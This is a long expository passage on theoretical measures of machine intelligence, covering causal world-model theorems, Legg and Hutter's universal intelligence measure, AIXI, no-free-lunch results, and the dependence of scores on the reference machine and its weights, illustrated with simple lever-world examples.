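In their later paper, Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed worlds takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one. Suppose a warning light comes on whenever a machine overheats. To plan in the unchanged world, an agent only needs to know that the two go together. If someone unscrews the bulb, the agent needs to know that the heat causes the light and not the reverse. This gives evaluators a reason to vary how the environments work as well as the tasks in them. Hundreds of tasks on one fixed copy of a website leave much of an agent's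 causal knowledge untested.

### Objections to the assumptions

A critical review on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, calls it unnatural that the agent in the 2024 theorem is told directly what has changed. Real agents have to find this out through their senses. Richens and Everitt anticipate this objection. An agent that copes without being told could also cope when told, by ignoring the information, so it must have the same causal knowledge. This answer saves the theorem, but the theorem still doesn't explain how an agent finds out which environment it is in, and this ability separates a learner from a hardwired policy.

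The same review calls the term "world model" misleading, because saying that a mind contains a world model is a claim about its parts, and the theorem shows only that an outsider can reconstruct a model from the agent's decisions. The objection also applies to the 2025 theorem. An agent could also plan with world models without keeping one. It could repeatedly generate a few candidate models, fit them to its data, use them to improve its plan and throw them away. Its behaviour could match that of an agent that stores an overall picture of the world, but someone searching its memory would never find one. This would generally take more computation, so it might still be possible to prove that efficient agents must keep the two parts separate.

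Another objection is that the 2024 theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the world, which excludes almost everything a robot does. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) remove this restriction in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that act at random and cannot see the full state. The extended theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose its side of each bet already succeeds at least half as often as the best policy, and nothing can be learned from its choices. Cifuentes also points out that the bets are odd. Once the agent has chosen a side, it can move entirely at random and still be optimal, because it will eventually reach the right state and delay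 is not penalized. It only needs to do the arithmetic to choose the better bet. If slow success counted for less, the theorem might no longer hold. Success at these goals therefore differs from success at the tasks that evaluators normally set.

In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav also allow hidden states, but assume the evaluator can reset the world and repeat a history. That assumption is realistic for software tests, but less so for a robot in a factory.

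*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces competence at every goal with a good average over a distribution of tests, which is much closer to a benchmark score. The result also covers memory. Suppose an event has a 75% chance after one history and a 25% chance after another, and the agent's memory doesn't distinguish the two. However the agent bets on the event, its chance of success averaged over the two histories will be 50%, a third below the best possible 75%. An agent with a smaller shortfall must have a memory that distinguishes the two histories.

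This works only if the tests include enough bets where "yes" is clearly right and enough where "no" is. Otherwise a policy that always answers "yes" could do very well, just as "always left" does when world L has nearly all the weight. Nayebi also stresses that the structure an agent must have depends on the tests, since no theorem can prove that it must track differences that never affect its score. To draw conclusions about memory, an evaluator has to include pairs of situations that look the same at the moment of decision but have different histories and different right answers.

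A recovered model that is accurate on average may still be wrong where it matters. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that in the worst case all of the error can fall on a single action in a single state. It also shows that a world model can be constructed to make an agent's performance look acceptable when the agent falls short in the real environment. Extracting a plausible model from an agent's behaviour is therefore not enough to show that the agent is competent.

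### Can one complex environment be enough?

All these results use many environments or many goals. But there is also an argument that a single environment can select for learning if it is complex enough.

An agent moves through an endless row of rooms, each with two levers. In each room, one lever gives a reward and the other gives 0, and a coin toss before the game has decided which is which. The agent gets one pull in the first room, two in the second, and so on. If it follows the rule "switch levers after every 0", it misses the reward at most once per room. After 100 rooms, it has missed the reward on at most 100 of its 5,050 pulls, or about 2%, and this share keeps falling towards zero. No finite table can store the results of infinitely many coin tosses, but the rule doesn't depend on those results, so it does just as well in every other row of rooms of this kind.

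The general argument starts with an environment μ of infinite Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that no program can reproduce it. Suppose that some policy π, written as a finite program, does as well in μ in the long run as any policy could. If μ were the only such environment, "the environment in which π is optimal in the long run" would be a finite description of μ. If there were 500 such environments, adding μ's position in a list of them would complete the description. Since μ has no finite description, π must be optimal in infinitely many environments. The argument's conclusion is that π is a learning algorithm for all of them.

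This sketch needs some repairs. A rigorous version would have to assume that μ has no finite description, because a finite description can single out something that no program can compute. It would also have to rule out environments with an endless supply of unpredictable traps. If one wrong pull in any room could end the game, no finite program would do well in the long run.

A larger problem is that the complexity may have nothing to do with which actions are best. Suppose world L runs forever and has a screen that shows random dots. No program can reproduce this environment, yet "always left", which learns nothing, is optimal in it and in infinitely many others with different dots. The row of rooms selects for learning because the coin tosses change which lever gives reward. The same conflict between best actions makes a class of environments diverse.

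One environment can therefore replace many if it keeps putting the agent in new situations that call for different actions. But any real test must stop after a finite number of rooms. If it stops after 100, a fixed list of 100 levers outperforms the rule, unless the evaluator tosses the coins again for every run.

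## Testing against every computable environment: the universal intelligence measure

The universal intelligence measure covers every computable environment, so nobody can accuse the evaluator of picking environments that suit a particular hardwired policy. Legg and Hutter began with an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they modelled on experts' definitions of human intelligence. To turn this into a formula, they had to decide which environments to include, how to limit the reward in each, and how much each should count.

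### Why the class is all computable environments

Legg and Hutter argue that a test of intelligence needs as large a class of environments as possible. Their example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

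The largest candidate class of environments contains every rule that assigns a probability to each response after each history. This class is too large. It contains more rules than there are finite descriptions, so nobody could write most of them down or run them on a computer, and most would have little structure for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter therefore keep only the computable environments, whose probabilities a program can calculate.

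The restriction still allows environments to involve chance. No program can predict a series of coin tosses, but a very short one can assign heads a probability of one half. The restriction also sets no upper limit on complexity. Some critics object that the real universe may not be computable. Legg and Hutter reply that no known physical law, including those of quantum theory, is uncomputable in this sense. Even if physicists found one that was, a computable approximation of the universe would still be very accurate in a huge range of situations.

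### Why the total reward cannot exceed 1

A fixed discount factor limits how far ahead an agent has reason to plan. Legg and Hutter object that for any such horizon, some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. They considered dividing the reward at step i by i², which makes an agent look ahead in proportion to its age, much as people do. They chose instead to cap the total reward, which they found simpler.

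This leaves the trade-off between early and late reward to each environment. One of their example environments gives at most 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on, so it can run forever without total reward exceeding the cap. The cap also keeps every value between 0 and 1, so no environment can dominate the score just by giving rewards in the thousands.

Bounding the total reward excludes an environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, unless someone rescales its rewards. Legg and Hutter admit that it would be strange to expect the universe to respect such a bound. They reply that rewards don't come from the universe itself; a reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and whoever supplies the interpretation can keep it within limits.

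### Why simpler environments count for more

Weights on an infinite class of environments must be unequal to have a finite sum. There are only finitely many programs below any given length, so the weights must shrink towards zero as the programs get longer, which favours simplicity to some extent. The evaluator still has to choose how fast they shrink, and could give a particular complex environment more weight than a particular simple one.

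Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, to decide how to weight the environments. Intelligence tests often ask for the next number in a sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone answers 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. People who write such tests count 10 as correct because it follows from the simpler rule. Similarly, many hypotheses fit what an agent has seen so far in an unknown environment. Legg and Hutter conclude that a test should reward agents, on average, for preferring the simpler hypotheses, and that it can do this by giving simpler environments more weight.

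An intelligent agent does well on average but can still do badly in a particular environment. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" earns the player the note and each "no" loses it. After twelve rounds, a sensible player will say "yes" again, but the thirteenth "yes" gets the player shot. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider "yes" the intelligent answer, and a single unlucky environment has little effect on a score that covers all environments.

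*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force. The number puzzle shows that people expect puzzle writers to use simple rules, but it isn't evidence that the worlds an agent will face are mostly simple. The universal intelligence measure still rewards agents that assume simple worlds are more likely.

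An environment's complexity is also different from its difficulty. A complex environment may give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even a policy that does nothing is optimal. Legg and Hutter still weight environments by complexity because Occam's razor concerns how complex a hypothesis about the world is, regardless of how hard it is to earn reward in that world.

### Why the weight is 2 to the power of minus the complexity

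The weight of an environment μ is 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity. Each additional bit of complexity halves the weight. Similarly, if a program is written by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of producing a particular 3-bit program is 1/8, and the chance for a particular 5-bit program is 1/32.

Legg and Hutter keep the sum of the weights finite by using a "prefix" reference machine, on which no valid program is the beginning of another. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so if every string were the shortest program for some environment, each length would contribute a total weight of 1 and the sum would be infinite. On a prefix machine, a series of coin tosses can produce at most one valid program, so the probabilities of all the programs, and hence the weights, add up to at most 1.

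The complete measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. In words: find the policy's expected total reward in each environment, halve it once for every bit in the environment's shortest program, and add up the results. The score always lies between 0 and 1.

Some critics have argued that a universal measure of intelligence is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which states roughly that all problem-solving methods do equally well on average when every problem counts equally. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because the measure does not count all environments equally.

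### The lever worlds under the measure

A perfect run in either lever world earns 10, so the rewards must be divided by 10 to stay within the cap. Suppose the shortest program for L is 3 bits long and the shortest for R is 5 bits. (Real programs would be longer and closer in length.) L then has a weight of 1/8 = 0.125 and R a weight of 1/32 ≈ 0.031.

| Policy | Value in L | Value in R | Contribution to Υ |
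|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1.0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Learner | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.125 + 0.9 × 0.03125 ≈ 0.153 |
| Always right | 0 | 1.0 | 0.031 |

The learner still scores highest, but by a smaller margin. When the two worlds counted equally, "always left" scored about 53% as much as the learner. Now it scores about 82% as much, because left is the correct choice in the world that counts four times as much as the other. "Always right" is equally simple and earns as much in the world where right is correct as "always left" earns in the other, but its overall score is only a quarter of that of "always left".

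These numbers are only two terms of an infinite sum. Together, L and R have a weight of about 0.156, which leaves up to 0.844 for all other environments. Results in those environments could easily erase the learner's lead of 0.028.

### How simple agents rank

Nobody can add up the whole sum, but Legg and Hutter argue that some agents must score higher than others.

An agent that acts at random will score low, since it cannot exploit even the simplest pattern. It still earns some reward, because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does.

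Deep Blue is an example of a specialised agent. It excels only at chess, which has a tiny weight in the measure. If the shortest program for chess and an opponent were 1,000 bits long, a perfect record at chess would add at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, to the score.

A very simple learning agent keeps a table of the average reward that has followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the highest average for its current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. Its behavior is close to a reflex, since it responds only to the current observation and seeks only the next reward, but it learns which responses bring more reward. Legg and Hutter argue that it beats a random agent in almost all environments, and that it outscores Deep Blue because Deep Blue misses even trivial patterns outside chess.

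Two changes improve the agent. In one environment, the agent earns a reward only if its action differs from its previous one. The simple learner cannot discover this rule, but a version that keeps statistics on the last two steps can. Another environment is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward at every step. Climbing earns nothing, but climbing and then sliding down at the next step earns over five times as much as resting for two steps. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from an occasional random climb, while one that adds up the next two expected rewards will climb.

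This gives a plausible order, from random behaviour and narrow specialists through reflexes to memory and planning, but Legg and Hutter support it with informal arguments rather than calculated scores. An agent with a longer memory has more table entries to fill, so it learns more slowly in worlds where the current observation is enough. Slow learning lowers its score substantially, because the cap forces many environments to give most of their reward early. Legg and Hutter say that more memory helps "in general", but they don't show that the gains outweigh these losses. They also leave open where a human would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing signals from human senses, so people might do worse than some algorithms in unfamiliar environments.

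### What Legg and Hutter claim for the measure

Legg and Hutter's first claim is that no well-defined measure could be more general than theirs, because a more general one would have to include a problem that no computer could pose.

Legg and Hutter also claim that the measure is free of human bias. The designers of an IQ test have to decide how many verbal, logical and visual problems to include, and their culture influences that decision. The universal measure instead weights environments by program length. But Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) also allows the evaluator to measure complexity relative to background knowledge such as Wikipedia, which gives more weight to environments that are easy to describe using that knowledge. This may make the test more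 relevant to our world, but it reintroduces human choice because the evaluator has to select the background knowledge.

Finally, the tester does not set a ceiling on difficulty, because the universal class has no hardest environment. An exam does have a ceiling, so it cannot distinguish two candidates who both answer every question correctly. The score is also absolute, unlike an IQ, which compares a person with a population. In their 2006 paper, Legg and Hutter add that an agent cannot adapt to the test by repeating it, because the measure covers every environment.

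The measure includes every computable environment but does not weight them equally. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits determine the score almost completely, although almost all environments are more complex. Any single environment above that limit has a weight below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. But there are so many of them that their combined weight falls much more slowly as the limit rises, so the figure of 100 is better read as an illustration than as a real boundary.

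### AIXI, the policy with the highest score

Hutter introduced AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximises the measure, in 2000. An agent's score, Υ, is its expected reward when it is placed in an environment drawn at random, with probability equal to the environment's weight, and isn't told which one it is in. (If the weights add up to less than 1, there is some chance that no environment is drawn and the agent gets no reward.) Legg and Hutter express this as an identity: a policy's score over all environments equals its value in one environment that is a mixture of them all. AIXI is therefore the policy with the highest expected reward in that mixture.

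AIXI plays it as follows:

1. It starts by giving every computable environment a probability in proportion to 2^(−K(μ)).
2. After each observation and reward, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted them well and lowers that of the others, using Bayes' rule.
3. It considers every possible sequence of future actions and responses, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

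Suppose the lottery contained only worlds L and R. With the weights above, L would start at 80% and R at 20%. Pulling left first and then adapting is worth 0.153, compared with 0.144 for pulling right first and then adapting, so the agent pulls left. If that pull earns 0.1, the agent must be in L, and if it earns 0, it must be in R. The agent then adapts to that world, so AIXI for these two worlds is the same agent as the learner.

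AIXI is optimal in the sense that it has the best weighted average across environments, but it does not do best in every one. In world R, for example, "always right" earns 1.0 and the learner 0.9. AIXI gets no bonus for exploring, so it tries something new only when what it might find out is worth more than the reward it expects to give up.

Hutter proved that AIXI approaches optimal performance in every environment of the broad kinds where a general agent can do so at all. Researchers conjectured that it would eventually act optimally in every computable environment, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that this turned out to be false. With a badly chosen weighting, AIXI may never learn to act optimally, although adding a suitable exploration method can solve the problem.

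### Why neither can be computed

Υ and AIXI are both uncomputable because they depend on the Kolmogorov complexity of environments, which no program can compute in general. Even with a list of all the complexities, AIXI would be far too slow to run. With two possible actions and two possible responses per step, there are 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible futures over 30 steps, and AIXI would have to evaluate them under infinitely many environments.

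Legg and Hutter accept that their measure is a definition of intelligence and not a practical test, and compare it to the definition of a random sequence. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no significant regularity of any kind, and no finite set of checks can establish that. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter think it is better to define the ideal properly and then look for better tests, for example by sampling programs and replacing Kolmogorov complexity with something computable.

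The measure does not rule out agents that work by lookup table. The philosopher Ned Block imagined such a machine, which seems intelligent because it consults a gigantic table of prepared answers. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care how an agent gets a high score, only that it works in a wide range of environments.

Such a table could even be finite. It could list AIXI's action for every possible history in the first T steps. The rewards in each environment add up to at most 1, and so do the weights, so the part of the score that comes after step T shrinks towards zero as T grows. A large enough table therefore gets arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. The theorem that excluded finite tables from growing classes does not rule them out here, because it relies on counting every new starting condition as much as the old ones, while the universal measure gives new environments less and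 less weight.

Since any finite table can be written as a program, computable policies can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum. But there is no general procedure for finding them, and they would be far too large to build.

### AGI, superintelligence and AIXI on one scale

Researchers still use the measure as a theoretical yardstick. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to discuss how AI might develop beyond human level. Legg and Hutter are among its 14 co-authors.

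One proposed continuum of intelligence has three landmarks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) outperforms large groups of experts in virtually everything that people do. An example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A system like AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at Go, does not count as ASI. AIXI is the upper end of the scale, which real systems can only approach.

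Genewein and colleagues put no numbers on the scale, and they call the score hypothetical and their use of it "not literal". They argue that intelligence forms a continuum under this measure, so they do not need exact thresholds for AGI and ASI as long as the gap between the two is large. They define progress in AI as a rise in this score, or in performance on another very broad set of tasks. Two systems with the same score below the maximum may be good at very different things.

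They argue that because AIXI learns from scratch, it should be compared on benchmarks with other learning algorithms, such as a language model's architecture and training method, and not with a model that has already been trained. A specialised method, such as training a large neural network, may do better than AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. But as the set broadens towards the full measure, AIXI is guaranteed to do better eventually, provided that it receives all the same training data.

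This guarantee depends on how the set grows. If evaluators keep adding office work, programming and games, their score approaches an average over tasks that people care about, weighted however the evaluators choose. To approach the universal measure, they would also have to add environments that nobody cares about and weight every environment by the length of its program.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for AI meant to be useful in ours. They suggest that one could restrict the environments to tasks of "current and future human interest", but a strict limit would invalidate many of the guarantees for AIXI. A softer alternative is to keep every environment and give more weight to the relevant ones, for instance by choosing a different reference machine.

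They do not offer the measure as a way to test real systems. They call it an unsolved problem to measure general intelligence above human level with a finite, practical benchmark. Above that level, human experts can no longer provide the standard, and AI developers may exhaust a benchmark or exploit its flaws. Their candidate solutions include competitive games between AI systems, tests designed by other AI systems, and compression problems generated by a program at chosen levels of complexity.

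## Why including every environment can make the test uninformative

For almost anything an agent might do, the class of all computable environments contains one environment that rewards the behaviour and another that punishes it. The score can therefore separate good policies from bad ones only if some environments count for more than others, and choosing the weights raises further problems.

### Equal weights and the no-free-lunch theorem

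If the rewarded lever can change from one step to the next, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lever worlds, one for each sequence of ten rewarded levers. World L is "left" ten times in a row, and World R and the alternating world are two of the others. If an evaluator includes all 1,024 and weights them equally, every policy averages a total reward of exactly 5.

Before the first pull, left gives the reward in 512 of the worlds and right in the other 512. The result rules out half of the worlds, but in the remaining 512, left gives the reward on the second pull in half and right in the other half. The same is true of every later pull. Each pull therefore earns 0.5 on average, whether the agent learns from its rewards, follows a fixed sequence or tosses a coin. The learner earns 10 in world L and 9 in world R, but it averages 4.991 in the other 1,022 worlds, where "always left" averages exactly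 5.

Replacing the average with the median or the worst case does not help, because every deterministic policy has the same distribution of total rewards. Given a deterministic policy and the ten rewards it earned, you can work out each pull and therefore which lever paid each time. Each of the 1,024 possible reward records therefore comes from exactly one world, so every deterministic policy earns 10 in one world, 0 in one world and 5 in 252 worlds.

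This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem covers algorithms that search for the highest value of an unknown function by checking one point at a time, never repeating a point. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) points out that, averaged over all possible functions, an algorithm that moves towards higher values finds the maximum no sooner than one that moves towards lower values. Work after the 1997 paper showed that all algorithms perform equally well on average if and only if any two functions that have the same values in a different order are equally probable.

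Hibbard proves a version for agents in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), which also appears in *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011). The environments are finite-state machines, in which a table gives the next state, observation and reward for each state and action. Hibbard assumes that all machines with the same number of states count equally and that no machine ever returns to an earlier state. Every agent then scores the plain average of the possible rewards, which is 0.5 if they are 0 and 1.

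The proof pairs each machine that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state with an otherwise identical machine that gives 0. The agent is equally likely to reach that state and take that action in both, because it has seen the same things up to that point. Both rewards therefore come up equally often, whatever the agent's policy. The ban on repeated states matters because an agent that returned to a state could remember which actions had been rewarded there.

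Hibbard thinks the ban on repeating states is realistic, since the second law of thermodynamics keeps the physical universe from ever returning exactly to an earlier state. People can still learn because new situations resemble old ones, and similar actions tend to have similar results. Weighting all environments equally removes this regularity, so the past gives no information about the future.

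### How much simplicity weighting restores

The best reply to the no-free-lunch argument is to reject equal weights. If worlds L and R each get a quarter of the weight and the other 1,022 worlds share the remaining half, "always left" still averages 5. The learner now averages about 7.2, because a reward from the left lever is now evidence that left will give a reward again.

Equal weights can also be rejected on principle, because they put almost all the weight on worlds without any pattern. Fewer than one in 1,000 sequences of a given length can have a program more than ten bits shorter than the sequence itself. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the theorem's practical importance depends on which problems actually occur and how well they match a learner's assumptions. For programs that learn from labelled examples, *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor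 in Supervised Learning* (2011) replaces the uniform weighting with one that favours low Kolmogorov complexity.

Everitt and colleagues prove that simplicity weighting breaks the tie between search algorithms once there are enough points to search. They compare functions that are 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. If the 1 is at the first point, a short program can describe the function, however many points there are. But short programs cannot describe every position in a very large space, so some of these functions need longer programs and get less weight. The functions all have the same values in a different order, so the algorithms would tie only if the functions had equal weights.

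Simplicity weighting may allow only a small advantage, however, because simple worlds can also be hard. The rule "switch levers after every 0" earns nothing in the world where the rewarded lever alternates, starting with right. For any computable policy that does not act at random, a program can simulate the policy and always put the reward on the lever it doesn't choose. This program is only slightly longer than the policy's own, so for every simple policy there is a fairly simple world in which it earns nothing.

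Everitt and colleagues use the same idea to show that a search algorithm's expected search time still grows in proportion to the number of points. One reason is that some functions have a single 1, and finding it among 999 equally likely points takes 500 checks on average, whatever the method, even though about ten bits are enough to specify its position. Everitt and colleagues warn against reading too much into this result, because the guaranteed share of points to check can be minute. For an algorithm with a 100-bit description, it may be only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so real algorithms may still differ greatly. The result also concerns search time, which can grow without limit, so it doesn't show that scores on the universal intelligence measure, which lie between 0 and 1, are close together.

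### Every policy is Pareto optimal

An evaluator could try to avoid weights by discarding any policy if another does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The remaining policies are Pareto optimal. The test works when the class of environments is small. If the class contains only worlds L and R, "always left" fails because the learner earns the same 10 in L, and 9 instead of 0 in R.

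Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy, even a hardwired one, is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments. This means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, so testing for Pareto optimality over this class rules out no policy.

1. If B does better than A somewhere, the two policies must choose different actions after some history that both can reach.
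2. Build an environment that produces the observations and rewards of that history, whatever the agent does.
3. At the point where A and B part, the environment gives the highest reward forever if the agent takes A's action, and zero forever if it doesn't.
4. A beats B in this environment, so the claim is false.

The environment is computable even if A is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) extends the proof to stochastic policies. The environment then rewards an action that A is more likely than B to take.

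"Always left" and the learner first choose different levers after the left lever has given a 0. In the protective environment, the first pull always gives 0. If the second pull is left, that pull and all later ones give 1. Otherwise, every pull gives 0. "Always left" therefore earns 9 there, and the learner earns 0.

Adding one such environment only ensures that the learner does not dominate "always left". A more patient learner could try left once more before switching, which would earn 10 in L, 8 in R and 9 in the new world. That is at least as good as "always left" in all three and better in R. But this policy also differs from "always left" after two zeros, and the full class contains an environment that rewards staying with left at that point too. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". They need only a finite number of states, so Pareto optimality becomes trivial in much smaller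 classes as well.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski, explains that decision theorists normally proceed in two steps. They first discard every option that another option dominates, which is almost uncontroversial. They then choose among the rest, and no method for doing so is clearly best. When the test includes every computable environment, the first step discards nothing because no option dominates another.

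A defender of the universal intelligence measure can reply that the measure never relied on this step, because it adds up weighted values and most buddy environments have tiny weights. If the history that separates two policies consists of 1,000 random bits, the program for the buddy environment needs roughly 1,000 bits to store it, so the environment's weight is around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but the theorem shows that every other policy is too. The ranking of policies therefore depends entirely on the weights.

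### The choice of reference machine

The earlier scores for the lever worlds are based on a 3-bit program for L and a 5-bit program for R. On another reference machine, the lengths could be reversed.

| Policy | Score if L takes 3 bits and R 5 | Score if L takes 5 bits and R 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Always right | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| Learner | 0.153 | 0.144 |

The two hardwired policies swap ranks, while the learner stays ahead of both. A larger difference in length would put the learner behind "always right". If R's program is four bits shorter than L's, R has 16 times L's weight. In units of L's weight, "always right" then scores 16 and the learner scores 15.4, because the learner tries left first and so loses a tenth of the reward in R.

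The guarantee that changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program helps little here. A 20-bit difference hardly matters for the complexity of a long string, but it can change a weight by a factor of about a million. In *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) points out that the guarantee is least useful for short programs, which carry much of the weight. With a suitable machine, the formula can approximate any computable weighting, so he calls it a "metadefinition" that leads to virtually any performance measure.

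Hibbard shows how to build a machine that gives any chosen environment half of the maximum possible weight:

1. The one-bit program "1" produces the chosen environment.
2. Every other working program must start with n + 1 zeros, followed by an ordinary program.

The chosen environment then has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have less than 2⁻ⁿ, which is under 0.001 when n = 10. If the chosen environment is a chess game, a program that plays it perfectly but can do nothing else scores at least 0.5, and no agent can beat that score by as much as 0.001. The machine is still universal because it can run every program.

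Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior". A prior is a set of weights on environments that represents the agent's beliefs before it has seen anything. They choose any computable policy, such as "always left", and add an environment that behaves like the normal mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows that policy. Once the agent deviates, the reward is zero forever. This environment might get a weight of 0.5 and the normal mixture 0.01.

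AIXI with this prior starts about 98% sure that disobedience leads to permanent punishment. Obeying never changes that belief, because the two possibilities look identical until it disobeys. It expects at most about 0.02 from disobeying, so it will keep pulling the left lever as long as it expects more than that from obeying. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent must predict a sequence of bits, and the dogma gets only every third bit right. AIXI follows the dogma and does worse than random guessing.

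The measure uses the same kind of weights as AIXI, so the evaluator's choice of weights can also determine which agents score well. Leike and Hutter prove that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of weights. They also prove that a version of AIXI built for one set of weights can score almost zero under another. The evaluator only needs an environment that gives zero reward forever after AIXI's first action and maximum reward forever after any other first action. If this environment has 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

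When only the first m steps count, some machines give every policy the same score. Leike and Hutter construct one by requiring each program to begin with m extra bits. Each bit determines whether the machine swaps the agent's two possible actions at that step. (The proof counts every program for an environment, not just the shortest.) For ten steps, world L becomes 1,024 programs of equal length, one for each sequence of rewarded levers. The no-free-lunch result therefore returns even though the weighting formally favours short programs.

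### The search for a natural machine

These machines all look contrived, and one could try to exclude them by requiring short translators, in both directions, between the chosen machine and some ordinary one. Leike and Hutter calculate how long the translators would be. In the example above, running an ordinary program on the dogmatic machine takes about six extra bits, while the translator in the other direction has to include a description of the dogma. A length limit would therefore exclude elaborate dogmas, but it might allow a simple one such as "always left". Someone also has to choose the ordinary machine, so Leike and Hutter conclude that the requirement only moves the problem to that choice.

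Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to avoid that choice of machine by using the idea that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. He compares an ordinary machine with one built to favor a particular string of a million random bits. Given random input, the ordinary machine produces this string with a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The second machine prints the string if the input is "0", and if the input starts with "1", it runs the rest as an ordinary program. It therefore produces the string with a probability of more than one half. The second machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the first, while the first needs about a million bits to imitate the second.

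To turn this into a measurement, he feeds random bits to a universal machine. After reading each bit, the machine behaves from then on like a machine that is often different from the original, so the bits produce a random walk among machines. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, that share could measure how natural the machine is. Averaging complexity over all machines, weighted by these shares, would then give values that did not depend on anyone's choice of machine.

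No such shares exist. Müller constructs an endless chain of machines, each of which imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so a walk that enters the chain may never leave it. The method works for some restricted sets of machines, but someone has to choose the set.

Renaming a machine's outputs produces another machine that is equally natural. Müller also argues that this ambiguity will remain in any attempt to remove the dependence on the machine. For example, swapping the names "left" and "right" is enough to reverse the order of the two hardwired policies.

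Leike finds one nontrivial standard of performance, asymptotic optimality, that does not depend on the weights. A policy is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment, its expected future reward approaches the best still possible. AIXI does not meet this standard, but an agent that uses Thompson sampling does. Such an agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again.

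A policy can fail for any finite number of steps and still meet this standard in the end, so no finite test can show whether it does. Leike and Hutter add that a policy may even meet the standard by entering a trap. Once no action can earn a reward, zero is the best possible result.

### A few environments determine most of the score

Even with an agreed machine, a finite set of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score on the universal measure, as Hibbard notes, because the weights have a finite sum. He adds that a few lucky early actions in simple, heavily weighted environments can give a poor agent a lead that a better agent cannot make up in difficult environments.

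How simple these environments are depends on how the machine encodes programs. In one of Hernández-Orallo's examples, programs consist of 4-bit characters, one of which marks the end. If every program produced a different environment, half the total weight would belong to programs of at most 11 characters, or 44 bits. With 12-bit characters, that limit would rise to about 2,840 characters, or 34,000 bits. The decisive environments may therefore be quite complex, but the encoding still determines which ones they are.

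Hibbard doubts that simple environments should get more weight. Occam's razor favors short programs as explanations of what an agent has seen, but in a test the programs are the problems the agent has to solve. Longer programs tend to pose harder problems, which arguably deserve more weight. Hernández-Orallo also thinks that an evaluator should give difficult problems at least as much weight as easy ones. He proposes measuring an environment's difficulty by its solution, for example by the length of the shortest policy that does acceptably well, and setting the weight of each difficulty level directly.

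### Manski's objection to Occam's razor

Dominitz and Manski reject the principle behind the weights. They object that "simplicity" is vague and that people differ widely in what they find simple. They also know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. In their view, science suggests that the two coexist, as when elementary particles combine into galaxies and organic molecules into mammals.

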